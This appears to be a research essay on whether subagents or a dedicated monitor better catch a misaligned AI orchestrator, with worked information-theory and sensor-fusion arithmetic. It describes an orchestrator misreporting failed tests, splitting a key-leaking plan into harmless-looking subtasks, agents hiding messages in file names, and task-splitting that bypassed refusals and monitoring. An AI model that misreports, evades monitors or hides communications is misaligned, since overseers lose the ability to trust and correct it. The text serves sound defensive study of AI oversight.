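# Subagents or a Dedicated Monitor: Which Better Detects a Misaligned Orchestrator

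## Orchestrators, subagents and the two ways to watch them

An orchestrator is an AI agent that plans a job, splits it into tasks and assigns them to other agents, called subagents. An agent is a language model that uses tools, such as a web search or a command line, in a loop until it judges the work finished. Developers arrange groups of agents in several ways, some without a central agent. *InconLens* (2026), a paper on diagnosing inconsistent behaviour in these groups, counts the centralised design, in which one orchestrator directs a set of workers, among the most widely used.

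In the centralised design, the orchestrator decides what the job consists of, what each subagent is told about it, and what the person who requested it reads at the end. A misaligned orchestrator, one that pursues a goal its operators did not give it and would not accept, could use this control to hide what it is doing. Its subagents might notice something wrong in the work they receive and report it, or the operators could have a separate model read and judge the orchestrator's record. No published experiment appears to have scored both approaches on the same runs, so a comparison has to draw on experiments in related settings, accounts of deployed systems, and arithmetic with assumed numbers.

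### How a run works

*How we built our multi-agent research system* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a production system, the Research feature of Anthropic's Claude models, from start to finish. The feature answers open-ended questions by searching the web and other sources.

A run begins when a user submits a question. The orchestrator works out an approach and saves its plan to an external memory, because the system cuts off its context window, the text it can take in at once, at 200,000 tokens (words or pieces of words). The orchestrator then creates subagents and writes a task prompt for each. Anthropic found that a good task prompt needs an objective, an output format, guidance on tools and sources, and clear boundaries. Early versions of the orchestrator wrote much shorter prompts, like "research the semiconductor shortage". In one such run, a subagent studied the 2021 car chip shortage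 while two others duplicated each other's work on 2025 supply chains.

Each subagent works in its own context window. It searches, assesses the results, adjusts its next query, and returns condensed findings. The orchestrator combines these findings and decides whether to send out more subagents. In the 2025 version, it waited for each batch to finish, so it could not steer subagents mid-task, and the subagents could not coordinate. Once the orchestrator has enough material, another agent matches the claims in the draft to their sources, and the user receives the report. Simple questions need one agent and a handful of tool calls, while complex ones can take more than ten subagents. According to Anthropic, multi-agent work uses about 15 times as many tokens as a chat on average.

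Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, follows the same pattern, and its documentation describes more exactly what passes between the orchestrator and a subagent. According to Anthropic's *Subagents in the SDK*, the orchestrator passes down only the text of the task prompt. The subagent also starts with its own standing instructions, the project's instruction file and a list of its tools. It does not receive the orchestrator's conversation, tool results or standing instructions. Only the subagent's final message returns to the orchestrator, while the files the subagent opened and the commands it ran stay in its own context. The orchestrator may summarise that message again when it answers the user, so a subagent's findings can be condensed twice before a person reads them.

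In software work, this is often why developers use subagents. A test suite can print thousands of lines. Anthropic's *Create custom subagents* gives a sample instruction for a subagent to run the tests and report only the failing ones with their error messages, so the full output never reaches the orchestrator.

This separation has exceptions. Claude Code can start a "fork", a subagent that begins with a copy of the orchestrator's entire conversation. Some subagents can message other named agents in the session. By default, Anthropic also lets subagents create their own subagents, down to three layers, with up to 20 running at once. In the Research system, Anthropic recommends that subagents save some outputs directly to a file store and pass the orchestrator only a reference, which avoids what it calls a "game of telephone". Anyone checking the work can then compare the saved file with the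 orchestrator's account of it.

That account can be wrong without any bad intent. *Recognize Your Orchestrator* (2026) put a range of models in charge of seven worker agents on 679 tasks. One of its scores, "faithfulness", measured how accurately the orchestrator understood and used the workers' outputs without inventing anything. This is a measure of competence, but a careless orchestrator and a dishonest one can write the same false sentence in a final report, and whoever is watching may have only that sentence as evidence.

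### The watchers

Upward monitoring means that subagents watch the orchestrator and report what looks wrong. A subagent directly observes the files, test results and tool outputs in its own part of the job, while others may have only a description of them. It also needs a reporting channel to someone other than the orchestrator. Claude Code does not provide one by default, since a subagent's final message goes back to the agent that launched it. Operators who want upward monitoring have to add the channel and tell the subagents that it exists.

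A dedicated monitor is a separate model whose only job is to read an agent's record and score how suspicious it is. Storf, Barton-Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Black-Box Monitoring for Scheming in LLM Agents*, define a monitor as a language model plus a prompt. Their monitor reads the record of a finished run, writes out its reasoning, and gives a whole-number score from 1 to 10. If it refuses or produces no usable score, the run gets a 5. They chose a scale over a yes-or-no answer because the scale worked significantly better when false alarms had to be rare. Operators often want the monitor to be a trusted model, meaning one they judge very unlikely to deceive them. They can base that judgement on the model being less capable than the agent it watches.

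Designs differ in what the monitor reads. The orchestrator's full transcript records everything it read, wrote and did, including the replies it received from subagents and its chain of thought, which is the reasoning a model writes out before it acts or answers. Storf and colleagues removed the chain of thought from what their monitor saw, on the grounds that such reasoning can be illegible or can misrepresent how the model reached its decision. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025), however, holds that monitoring the reasoning can be far more effective than monitoring actions and outputs alone. The basic comparison gives the dedicated monitor the whole transcript, so an experiment that withholds the reasoning tests a weaker version of that monitor.

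A fair comparison also needs an all-transcripts monitor, a dedicated monitor that reads the subagents' transcripts as well as the orchestrator's. If subagents catch something that a monitor of only the orchestrator's transcript misses, the reason might be that they were taking part in the work, or merely that the monitor never saw the relevant transcripts. Only an all-transcripts monitor can separate these explanations. It is also practical, since Claude Code stores each subagent's transcript in a separate file and keeps the files for 30 days by default, according to Anthropic's documentation.

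One deployed system already does part of this. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a language-model classifier that approves or blocks the agent's riskier actions in place of a human. When the orchestrator delegates a task, the classifier checks it first and can block it. When the subagent finishes, the classifier reviews the subagent's full history of actions and, if something looks wrong, attaches a warning to the results.

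Two features of the design limit what the classifier can do about a misaligned orchestrator. First, it receives only the user's messages and the agents' tool calls. Anthropic removes the agents' prose so that an agent cannot persuade the classifier, and the tool outputs so that hostile text in a web page cannot reach it. Second, the warning goes to the agent that started the subagent. This makes sense if instructions planted in something the subagent read have hijacked it, which is the threat Anthropic had in mind for this check, but it would do little good if the orchestrator were the one misbehaving.

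### What counts as better detection

The detection rate is the share of harmful runs that a watcher flags, and the false-alarm rate is the share of harmless runs that it flags. Neither number means much without the other, since a watcher that flagged every run would have a perfect detection rate.

In Anthropic's figures for auto mode, detection and false alarms rise and fall together, although the figures count single actions rather than whole runs and mostly concern overeager agents rather than misaligned ones. The classifier works in two stages. A fast first stage caught 93.4% of 52 real dangerous actions but also blocked 8.5% of ordinary traffic. A slower second stage re-examines whatever the first one flags. Using both stages cut the false-alarm rate to 0.4%, but detection fell to 83%. Both stages use the same model, and their prompts differ only in the last instruction.

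A monitor that gives scores can make this trade at any point, because the operator chooses the score at which a run counts as flagged. A common way to summarise performance across all the possible thresholds is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The curve plots the detection rate against the false-alarm rate as the threshold moves, and Google's *Classification*, a lesson from a machine-learning course, explains the area under it as a probability. Applied to monitoring, it is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful run scores above a randomly chosen harmless one:

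AUROC = P(harmful run scores higher) + ½ × P(the two scores tie)

An AUROC of 1.0 means perfect ranking, and 0.5 is no better than chance. For example, if three harmful runs score 9, 6 and 3 and four harmless runs score 5, 4, 2 and 1, the harmful run scores higher in ten of the twelve harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is 10/12, or about 0.83. An operator who flags every score of 6 and above catches two of the three harmful runs with no false alarms. Lowering the threshold to 3 catches all three but also flags two of the four harmless runs.

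The AUROC is less useful when misconduct is rare, because much of it comes from thresholds that produce too many false alarms for any operator to use. Suppose ten of 10,000 runs are harmful and a monitor detects 90% of them. At a false-alarm rate of 5%, the operator gets nine real cases and about 500 false alarms. At 0.5%, there are about 50 false alarms, which a small team could plausibly read. Two monitors with the same AUROC can perform very differently at such low false-alarm rates. Storf and colleagues therefore use a partial AUROC, which counts only the part of the curve with false-alarm rates up to 20% and rescales the result so that a perfect monitor still scores 1.0. A random monitor then scores 0.1 rather than 0.5, so partial and ordinary AUROC scores can't be compared directly.

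One watcher beats another if it detects more harmful runs at the same false-alarm rate and with the same compute. A subagent that either files a report or stays silent gives no score, so upward monitoring may yield a single pair of detection and false-alarm rates, while a dedicated monitor yields a whole curve. Comparing them then requires moving the monitor's threshold until the false-alarm rates match. If the subagents' reports flag 60% of harmful runs and 2% of harmless ones, that 60% should be compared with the monitor's detection rate at 2% false alarms. If the subagents spend extra tokens on watching, the monitor should have the same token budget, which it might use to read the transcript several times.

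### Two cases

Two invented cases illustrate the comparison. In both, a company asks an orchestrator to prepare a new release of its software, and the orchestrator divides the work among eight subagents. One runs the test suite, and the others change the code, update the configuration, build the installer and write the release notes.

In Case A the orchestrator lies about a result. The subagent in charge of testing runs 412 tests and sees three fail. In its final report to the company, the orchestrator states that all tests passed. If the subagent listed the failures in its reply to the orchestrator, the orchestrator's transcript contains both the failures and the false claim, a few pages apart. But if the orchestrator asked only how many tests ran and how long they took, the reply is accurate and harmless, and the failures appear only in the subagent's own transcript. The subagent knows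 about the failures but does not ordinarily see the final report, so it can't tell that anyone lied.

In Case B, every subagent does honest work on a task that looks ordinary, but the tasks combine to cause harm. One subagent moves customers' access keys into the program's main settings file as part of a tidy-up. Another writes a crash reporter that attaches the settings file to each report to help engineers reproduce faults. A third updates a list of server addresses, changing the one that receives crash reports to an address belonging to an outsider. After the release, every crash sends a customer's keys to that outsider. None of the three subagents has seen the other two tasks, and none has an obvious reason to question its own, because a subagent receives its task where a user's request would normally appear. Anthropic gives this as the reason for checking tasks when the orchestrator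 delegates them, because from inside the subagent they "look fully authorized".

| Record | Case A: false test report | Case B: harmful combination |
|---|---|---|
| Orchestrator's transcript | The false claim; the failures as well, if the subagent's reply mentioned them | All eight task prompts, and any reasoning about how they fit together |
| One subagent's transcript | The failures, in the testing subagent's transcript only; not the claim | One ordinary-looking task and the work done on it |
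| All transcripts together | The failures and the claim | All eight tasks and the work done on each |

Measuring false alarms also requires a harmless twin of each case. Case A's twin is a release in which the same 412 tests ran and passed, and the report was true. Case B's twin uses the same eight tasks, word for word, except that the new address belongs to the company. The keys still end up in the crash reports, which is poor practice and might well alarm a careful reader, but they go to the company's own server, and the orchestrator has not betrayed the company.

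## What each monitor can and cannot see

A watcher can only detect what its view gives evidence of, however carefully it reads. The first question is therefore whether the subagents' views would add anything to the orchestrator's transcript if every watcher drew the best possible conclusions from what it saw. They would add nothing if the transcript already contained everything the subagents saw. Results from statistics and information theory make this precise and show when a subagent's view is worth having.

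### When a second view adds information

Let H stand for whether the run is harmful, T for the orchestrator's transcript, and S for what one subagent observes. The operator has to infer H from T, S, or both.

*Comparison of Experiments* (Blackwell, 1951) studies when one source of evidence is better than another for every purpose. It calls one experiment more informative than a second if any risk (expected loss) attainable with the second is also attainable with the first, whatever the available decisions and the losses from mistakes. Blackwell proved that this holds whenever someone who sees only the first result can imitate the second, which means producing, perhaps with random numbers, an outcome that has the right probabilities in every possible state of the world. A transcript that contains everything in S meets this condition because its reader can copy out the subagent's part and ignore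 the rest. The subagent's view therefore cannot be better than the transcript, however one weighs false alarms against missed cases.

The comparison is simpler for monitoring because a run has only two possible states, harmful and harmless. Blackwell (1953), in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments*, showed that with two states the ranking depends only on errors of the first and second kinds, here false alarms and missed harmful runs. T is at least as good as S for every operator if, at each false-alarm rate, the best detection rate from T is at least as high as the best from S. Many pairs of views cannot be ranked this way, since one may detect more harmful runs at a 1% false-alarm rate and the other may detect more at 10%.

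Information theory adds a measure of how much each view is worth. The mutual information between H and T, written I(H;T), is the average amount by which reading T reduces uncertainty about whether the run is harmful. The unit is the bit, and one bit is the uncertainty of a fair coin toss. The conditional mutual information I(H;S|T) is the further reduction that S brings, on average, to someone who has already read T. The two add up to the information in both views together:

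I(H; S and T) = I(H;T) + I(H;S|T)

Under the data processing inequality, processing a piece of evidence cannot increase the information in it. So if S is a copy, extract or summary of something in T, I(H;S|T) is zero. Upward monitoring can add information only when I(H;S|T) is above zero.

S can still be useful when T is the better of the two. *Quantifying unique information* (Bertschinger, Rauh and colleagues, 2013) divides the information in two sources into a part that both share, a part that only one of them has, and a part that appears only when the two are combined (synergy). I(H;S|T) is the sum of what only S reveals and what S and T reveal in combination. Researchers have proposed several ways to separate those two parts, but the sum is the same under all of them. A subagent's view that is worthless by itself can therefore still supply the missing evidence against an orchestrator,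 if someone compares it with the transcript.

A monitor that receives more information, measured in bits, is not always better. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell order* (2017) shows that one source of evidence can carry more bits than another and still be less useful for some decisions.

Suppose half of all runs are harmful. One watcher flags 90% of harmful runs and 10% of harmless ones, which provides 0.53 bits of information about whether a run is harmful. Another flags 30% of harmful runs and no harmless ones, which provides 0.17 bits. An operator who can tolerate false alarms on just 1% of harmless runs would have to discard nine in ten of the first watcher's flags at random, reducing its detection rate to 9%. The second watcher would still detect 30% of harmful runs, more than three times as many. Measuring information in bits is useful for checking whether a view contains any evidence,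 but the choice between two watchers depends on their detection rates at a false-alarm rate the operator can tolerate.

### Where a subagent's extra information comes from

Summaries are the most obvious source. A subagent reads much more than it returns, so T contains its conclusions while the material behind them is in S. *An Information Theoretic Perspective on Agentic System Design* (He, Narayan et al., 2025) studies this kind of loss in systems where a small model condenses a long document and a larger model answers a question from the condensed text. It treats the condensing model as a noisy channel, a line that passes on only part of the message. Nearly two-thirds of the errors traced to the condensing step were omissions, where the condensed text either contained no answer (33.3%) or left out details that the answer needed (30.4%). In the other 36.3%, the condensed text contained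 a wrong answer.

A stronger reader did not make up for a poor summary. On questions about patient records, enlarging the model that summarized the records from about 1 billion to 7 billion parameters improved accuracy by 60%, while enlarging the model that answered from those summaries from 70 billion to 405 billion improved it by only 12%. This is roughly what one would expect from the data processing inequality, since no reader can recover a fact that the summary omits. The result suggests that a more capable monitor would still miss facts that are absent from the orchestrator's transcript. However, the evidence comes from a related setting, in which the summarizing models were small and honest and the task was answering questions about documents.

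A misaligned orchestrator could make the loss worse, because it decides what the subagent should report. In Case A, the orchestrator never asked whether any tests had failed.

Files and running systems also hold facts that no agent has written down. A configuration file may differ from the description in a task prompt, or a program may contact a server that nobody has mentioned. In an experiment in *AI Organizations can be more effective but less aligned than individual agents* (Shen, Zhu and colleagues, 2026), coding agents had file and terminal access to a shared codebase, so they could look at much more than their tickets described. Agents can even use shared systems to pass messages. Anderson recounts in *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* that in the 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, OpenAI's agents used file names inside a package manager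 as a hidden message board. OpenAI cleared the first board without detecting it, and the agents later set up another.

A subagent can also compare what the orchestrator tells it with what it finds. Suppose a task prompt states that the database contains only invented test data, but the subagent opens it and sees real customers' names. The orchestrator's transcript contains the claim but no evidence against it, while the subagent has both the claim and the evidence. A subagent can therefore catch a lie told to it more easily than the lie in Case A, which the orchestrator tells the company in a report the subagent never reads.

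### Case A in bits

Suppose the tests fail in 10% of releases. The subagent's reply gives only the number of tests and the time they took, and the orchestrator always tells the company that the tests passed. The run is harmful when they in fact failed. Before anyone looks at any evidence, the uncertainty about H is

−(0.1 × log₂ 0.1) − (0.9 × log₂ 0.9) ≈ 0.33 + 0.14 = 0.47 bits

The transcript looks the same whether the tests passed or failed, so I(H;T) is zero. The subagent sees the test result, which determines H, so I(H;S|T) equals the full entropy of H, 0.47 bits. The best possible monitor of the transcript therefore has an AUROC of 0.5, while the subagent's view would allow 100% detection with no false alarms.

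A careful monitor might still notice from the transcript that the orchestrator claims the tests passed without having seen the results. That is enough to detect misconduct if the operator counts an unsupported claim as misconduct in itself. But the orchestrator makes the same unsupported claim in the 90% of releases in which the tests did pass, so the transcript doesn't show which releases are broken.

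Small changes to the assumptions move information from one view to the other. If the subagent lists the failures in its reply, its view adds no information beyond the transcript. In another version, the reply still omits the failures, but the orchestrator claims a pass in a random half of its reports and in the other half says only that the tests ran. The table gives the information in each view for all three versions, in bits, rounded to two decimal places.

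| Version of Case A | Transcript alone | Subagent's view alone | Both together | Added by the subagent's view to the transcript |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reply omits failures; orchestrator always claims a pass | 0 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 |
| Reply lists failures; orchestrator always claims a pass | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0 |
| Reply omits failures; orchestrator claims a pass half the time | 0.05 | 0.19 | 0.29 | 0.23 |

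When the orchestrator claims a pass only half the time, neither a subagent nor a monitor can tell on its own which runs contain a lie. A subagent that reported every test failure would catch all the lies, but half of its reports would be about runs in which the orchestrator had not lied, and it would flag about 5% of harmless runs. A monitor that flagged every claimed pass would also catch all the lies, along with 47% of harmless runs. A watcher who received both the subagent's test results and the orchestrator's final report could compare them and catch every lie with no false alarms.

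### Case B in bits

In Case B the evidence lies in how the tasks fit together. A simplified version shows how little a single subagent may know. The program has two files, one for settings and one for credentials, and its crash reports go to an outside firm. The orchestrator tells one subagent which file should hold the customers' keys and another which file the crash reporter should attach. If the orchestrator names the same file in both tasks, the keys leak. The four possible combinations of files are equally common.

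The subagent that stores the keys sees one of two ordinary instructions. Whichever it receives, the run is harmful half the time, so the instruction alone provides zero bits of information about H. The same is true of the subagent that writes the crash reporter. Together, the two instructions determine H and provide one full bit. This is a parity problem, in which the outcome depends on whether two values match. *Quantifying synergistic mutual information* (2012) uses the version where the outcome depends on whether they differ as the standard example of synergy.

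The same problem arises when harmful runs are rarer. Suppose the orchestrator picks the first file by tossing a coin and then makes the second match it in only 10% of runs. Each subagent still sees either file half the time, in harmful and harmless runs alike, so its view alone gives no information about H. The two views together give 0.47 bits. The problem also grows with the number of subagents. Suppose eight subagents each see one two-way choice, all combinations of choices are equally likely, and harm depends on whether an odd number of the choices go a particular way. Seven of the subagents could then pool everything they knew and still have no information about H.

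The orchestrator's transcript contains all the task prompts, so an ideal monitor that reads only the transcript gets the full bit, and the subagents' views add nothing. Case B therefore favours the dedicated monitor as strongly as the first version of Case A favours the subagent.

Parity is an extreme case, and real plans usually leave some trace in the parts. Suppose that harm requires three things, as in the original Case B: keys in the settings file, a crash reporter that attaches this file, and an outside address. If each occurs independently in half of all releases, all three occur together in one release in eight. A subagent that sees one of them should raise its estimate of harm from 12.5% to 25%. If it reported every such run, it would catch all the harmful ones but also flag 43% of the harmless ones. Its view provides about 0.14 of the 0.54 bits needed to determine whether a run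 is harmful, which is some evidence but far too little for an operator to act on.

### Evidence that local views miss what a group is doing

No experiment tests these two cases directly. Shen and colleagues come closest to showing what happens when each agent works on part of a job and the ethical constraints apply to all of it. They gave 12 tasks to a single agent and to an organisation of several agents running the same model. Ten tasks asked for a business proposal and two for software, and each set a business goal against ethical conduct. With Claude Opus 4.1, the organisations scored higher on business goals and lower on ethics than the single agent. For the proposals, the researchers measured ethics by adherence to Anthropic's published guidelines for the model.

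Single agents' proposals scored 2.92 points higher than organisations' on the seven-point ethics scale. Some of that gap came from single agents refusing the task, but 2.27 points remained after the researchers removed the refusals. Human raters who judged 74 proposals without knowing which system wrote them also scored single agents higher, with an average of 0.72 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.38 for organisations.

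Shen and colleagues attribute part of the gap to the division of labour. In the consultancy tasks, agents with broad roles raised ethical concerns, while those with narrow tasks, such as financial projections or web searches, did not consider them. Single agents saw the whole problem and always reasoned about ethics explicitly. In a software task to recommend news articles, single agents mostly combined a language model's predictions with fixed safeguards against misinformation, while the organisations mostly used a language model without such safeguards.

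Some agents also failed to act on information they had. Agents focused on their own subtasks ignored emails from colleagues who raised concerns, and later stopped writing to them. In one run of the news task, an agent that had the relevant facts, and had itself written a more balanced algorithm, still approved a colleague's plan that maximised misinformation.

The gap also depends on the model. With the newer Claude Opus 4.5, the ethics gap (on a scale from 0 to 1) fell from 0.483 to 0.045 in the consultancy tasks and from 0.154 to 0.007 in a task about treating sepsis patients, but stayed at 0.142 in the news task. The researchers found no general gap in two GPT models, although GPT-4.1 scored low on ethics even as a single agent. Better training can evidently help an agent apply a constraint to its own part of the job, but it can't help if that part contains no evidence, as in the parity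 example.

Anderson describes a broader pattern, in which a group can lack safety properties that each of its members has. His closest example to Case B is the hacking group GTG-1002, which used Claude in an espionage campaign that Anthropic disclosed in November 2025. The group had Claude divide the work into harmless-looking subtasks and then gave these to Claude subagents. According to Anderson, this bypassed both the subagents' refusals and Anthropic's monitoring. The case shows that the threat is real, but a detection rate can't be estimated from one incident. *Multi-Agent AI Control* (Makins, Angelini and colleagues), a study from the UK AI Security Institute, similarly found that monitoring agents one at a time becomes less likely to catch any of them as more of them coordinate.

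The best evidence of how much a monitor gains by reading the pieces together comes from *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026). In part of the benchmark, a user splits a harmful request into ordinary-looking ones and a single agent carries them out. With false alarms on at most 10% of harmless transcripts, a monitor that judged each of the agent's messages separately caught 78.4% of the harmful transcripts, while one that read the whole conversation up to each message caught 95.6%. AUROC was 0.904 for the first monitor and 0.960 for the second.

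Single messages in this benchmark gave an AUROC of 0.904, far above the 0.5 that a parity problem would produce, so they clearly revealed a good deal. But the figure probably overstates what a subagent could tell from its own task. The agent in the benchmark had read the entire conversation, and its latest message could reflect what came before, whereas a subagent that starts with only a task prompt has no such history. The transcripts are also synthetic, and the researchers caution that good results on them are not evidence of resistance to a deliberate adversary.

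The monitor that read whole conversations often raised the alarm too early. Its first flag fell between the agent's first harmful step and the completion of the harmful goal in only 16.6% of harmful transcripts, compared with 33.4% for the monitor that judged single messages. An early flag still counts as a detection if the operator reviews runs after they finish, but it is a problem if the monitor is supposed to stop a run at the right moment.

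The same monitor did no better than chance on a different threat, in which a tool result such as an email contains planted instructions. Its AUROC there was 0.521, while the monitor that judged single messages reached 0.921. Seeing the evidence is necessary for detection, but it was not enough here. The monitor saw the whole conversation, including the latest message, but failed because it had been told to judge the intent of the tasks taken together. When Pramod and colleagues gave a monitor the same text but asked it to rate the agent's current action, AUROC rose to 0.985 on planted instructions and remained at 0.952 on divided requests.

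### What an all-transcripts monitor leaves to the subagents

An all-transcripts monitor costs more to run, but it can read every agent's records, so it has the decisive evidence in both cases. By Blackwell's argument, neither a single subagent nor all the subagents together can have a better view of anything in those records. Subagents therefore lose most of their advantage over a monitor of the orchestrator's transcript once that monitor can read their transcripts too.

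This holds only if the transcripts are complete and unaltered. Tool outputs are especially important: Claude Code's auto-mode classifier, which does not receive them, would see the command that ran the tests in Case A but not the three failures. Other records may shorten long outputs or leave out images, and operators eventually delete old transcripts. A subagent still has an advantage when it observes something the log omits, but a smaller one than a human employee would have. An employee may overhear a conversation or remember a meeting that nobody minuted, whereas a subagent knows about the run only through what enters its context, and operators can record nearly all of that.

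A subagent's ability to probe a live system is harder to replace. A monitor that reads a finished transcript has only the observations the agents made, whereas a subagent can make new ones. In Case B, the subagent that moves the keys could search the code for anything that reads the settings file and find the crash reporter, which is outside its own task. A monitor could later read the result in the subagent's transcript, but only if the subagent had chosen to search.

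Operators could give a monitor tools and a saved copy of the files, so it could run many of the same searches after the event. But the copy may be missing temporary files, and a remote server may respond differently a day later. Shen and colleagues' coding agents had the access needed for live checks, but the study did not measure whether such checks exposed misconduct by the agent that assigned the work.

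A subagent that probes also has to find the fact that distinguishes a harmful run from a harmless one. In both Case B and its harmless twin, a search of the code would show that crash reports contain customers' keys. A subagent that raised the alarm on finding this would do so in both runs. To tell them apart, it would have to find out who owns the address that receives the reports.

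## Turning many partial views into one verdict

An operator who asks eight subagents to watch the orchestrator can get up to eight reports about a run, each based on a different part of the work, and has to turn them into one decision. Engineers met the same problem in military surveillance, where scattered sensors each send a short message to a central processor called the fusion centre. The study of such systems is called decentralised detection. In *Decentralized Detection*, Tsitsiklis credits Tenney and Sandell (*Detection with Distributed Sensors*, 1981) with first studying the version that aims to minimise the expected loss from mistakes.

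Here the subagents are the sensors, and the fusion centre is whoever receives their reports: a person, a program or another model. A monitor that reads all the transcripts corresponds to a centralised system, in which the processor gets all the raw data. A fusion centre performs worse than a centralised processor because it has only partial information, although good processing at the sensors can make the loss small (Viswanathan and Varshney, 1997, *Distributed Detection With Multiple Sensors*).

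The theory gives the best way to combine reports when their error rates are known. No published experiment appears to have measured these rates for subagents watching an orchestrator, so the rates in the examples below are illustrative.

### Counting the reports

The simplest rules count reports. *A Game-Theoretic Approach for Adversarial Information Fusion in Distributed Sensor Networks* (2025) sets out the standard ones. The fusion centre raises the alarm if any sensor does under the OR rule, and only if all of them do under the AND rule. Both are special cases of the k-out-of-n rule, which requires at least k of the n sensors to report.

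Suppose each of eight subagents reports 25% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones. Suppose also that their errors are independent, so that knowing whether one subagent reported a run doesn't help predict whether another did, either among harmful runs or among harmless ones. All eight then miss a harmful run with probability 0.75⁸, or about 10%, so an operator who acts on any single report detects about 90% of harmful runs. The false-alarm rate is 1 − 0.99⁸, or about 7.7%.

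Requiring two reports removes the runs in which exactly one subagent spoke up:

0.900 − (8 × 0.25 × 0.75⁷) ≈ 0.900 − 0.267 = 0.633

Detection falls to 63%, but the same subtraction for harmless runs cuts false alarms to 0.27%.

| Reports required, out of eight | Detection rate | False-alarm rate |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 7.7% |
| 2 | 63% | 0.27% |
| 3 | 32% | 0.005% |
| 5 (a majority) | 2.7% | under 0.000001% |

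A dedicated monitor that detects 80% of harmful runs at a 1% false-alarm rate does better than the subagents at that rate. No rule in the table has a false-alarm rate of exactly 1%, but the operator can reach it by acting on every run with two or more reports and on a random tenth of those with only one. That detects about 66% of harmful runs. Acting on every run with at least one report detects 90%, with a false-alarm rate of 7.7%. The monitor could detect more or less than 90% at that rate, so the comparison there depends on the rest of its curve.

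The result changes with the number of subagents, and many weak subagents can outperform a strong monitor if their errors are independent. With 20 independent subagents of the same quality, requiring at least three reports to flag a run detects 91% of harmful runs and flags only 0.1% of harmless ones, which is better than the monitor on both measures.

Subagents also need a reliable way to report. *Decision Fusion in Wireless Networks* (Abdelkader, Al-Dweik and colleagues, 2026) lists the reliability of the reporting channel and the accuracy of the sensors among the factors that determine how well fusion works. If half of the eight subagents' reports were lost at random, acting on any report that arrived would detect 66% of harmful runs instead of 90%. An orchestrator that handled the reports itself could lower detection further by dropping the accurate ones.

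Nested subagents raise a related problem because a report might pass through several agents on its way up. Viswanathan and Varshney compare sensors that report directly to a fusion centre with sensors in a chain, where each sensor combines its own observation with the message from the previous one. With two sensors, the best chain is at least as good as the best direct arrangement. With many sensors, the chance of missing a signal falls much more slowly in a chain as more are added, and a broken link in the middle degrades performance considerably.

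### Why a majority vote fails here

The best-known argument for trusting a group comes from the Marquis de Condorcet, whose *Essai* of 1785 applied probability to the decisions of juries and voters. According to Swetz and Barnett's *Mathematical Treasures*, he wanted to know how a society could be sufficiently sure that such decisions were correct. His jury theorem concerns a choice between two options, one of which is right. If each voter has the same probability of being right, above one half, and the voters' errors are independent, the majority becomes more likely to be right as the number of voters grows, with the probability approaching certainty. When each voter is right 60% of the time, the majority is right 65% of the time with three voters and 73% with nine.

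The eight subagents seem to satisfy the theorem easily. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, each subagent is right about 98.9% of the time, because it raises no flag in nearly all harmless runs. A majority vote is right about 99.9% of the time, but so is an operator who never flags anything, and the vote misses 97% of harmful runs.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jury Theorems* (2021) explains the distinction behind this result. Condorcet's version requires voters to be right more often than not overall. A later version requires this whatever the facts are, so a juror must be more likely right than wrong both when the defendant is guilty and when the defendant is innocent. Subagents that notice a quarter of harmful runs fail the stricter condition, and adding more of them makes a majority less likely to detect misconduct.

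Adding subagents helps again if the operator sets the required share of reports between the rates at which a single subagent reports harmful and harmless runs. With 100 independent subagents, an average of 25 report a harmful run and one reports a harmless run, so requiring ten reports separates the two almost perfectly. The right threshold depends on these two rates, and there's no reason for it to be one half.

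### Weighing reports by reliability

Counting treats every report alike, which is a mistake if some subagents are in a much better position to know. Chair and Varshney (1986), in *Optimal Data Fusion in Multiple Sensor Detection Systems*, derived the best rule for combining independent yes-or-no decisions when each sensor's error rates are known. The fusion centre adds up a weight for each subagent and raises the alarm if the total is high enough. If d is a subagent's detection rate and f its false-alarm rate, the weights, in bits, are:

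- log₂(d / f) if it reports
- log₂((1 − d) / (1 − f)) if it stays silent

A report from one of the eight equal subagents adds log₂ 25, or 4.6 bits, of evidence for harm, while each silence subtracts 0.4 bits. One report and seven silences total about 1.8 bits, which multiplies the odds of harm by 3.6. If one run in 1,000 is harmful, a single report raises the probability of harm to only 0.36%. Two reports raise it to 11%, and three to 80%. Because all eight subagents have the same weights, the best rule here is to count the reports and act when they reach a threshold, which depends on how common harmful runs are and how bad each kind of mistake is.

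In Case A, one of the eight subagents ran the tests, and the other seven know nothing about them. In the version where the orchestrator always claims a pass, the failures the first subagent saw are enough to show that the run is harmful. Suppose this subagent reports 90% of harmful runs and 1% of harmless ones, while the other seven report 1% of runs of either kind. Viswanathan and Varshney mention the equivalent in sensor networks, where a signal may reach only some of the sensors because their coverage areas don't fully overlap.

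Acting on any report detects 1 − (0.1 × 0.99⁷), or about 91%, of harmful runs. Requiring two reports to guard against false alarms reduces detection to about 6%, because only the testing subagent has real evidence of the harm, and its report now counts only if one of the other seven raises a mistaken alarm in the same run.

The OR rule counts the testing subagent's reports, but it also counts reports from the other seven subagents. Those add less than one percentage point of detection and raise false alarms from 1% to 7.7%. Under Chair and Varshney's weights, a report from the testing subagent is worth 6.5 bits, while a report from any of the others is worth log₂(0.01 / 0.01), or zero. The operator therefore acts only on the testing subagent's reports and gets 90% detection at 1% false alarms. That would beat the monitor with 80% detection. A monitor limited to the orchestrator's transcript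 could do no better than chance in this version of the case.

The weights are hard to know. *Adaptive fusion by reinforcement learning for distributed detection systems* notes that the detection and false-alarm rates are not always available, and proposes estimating them by counting how often each detector agrees with the combined decision of the others. This might work for sensors that all observe the same thing. In Case A it would probably do harm, because the other seven subagents are nearly always silent, so the testing subagent's correct reports would look like errors.

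A language model that receives the reports could try to judge the sources itself. In one experiment in Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026), a model made decisions from the reports of four scripted scouts, one of which lied at a fixed rate. The reports partly overlapped, so a lie would eventually contradict an honest report. Newer models generally coped better. As the lying rate rose, route-choice accuracy stayed near 0.85 for Mythos 5 but fell to 0.62 for the Sonnet models. This check depends on overlapping reports, though, and in Case A nobody else has seen the test results.

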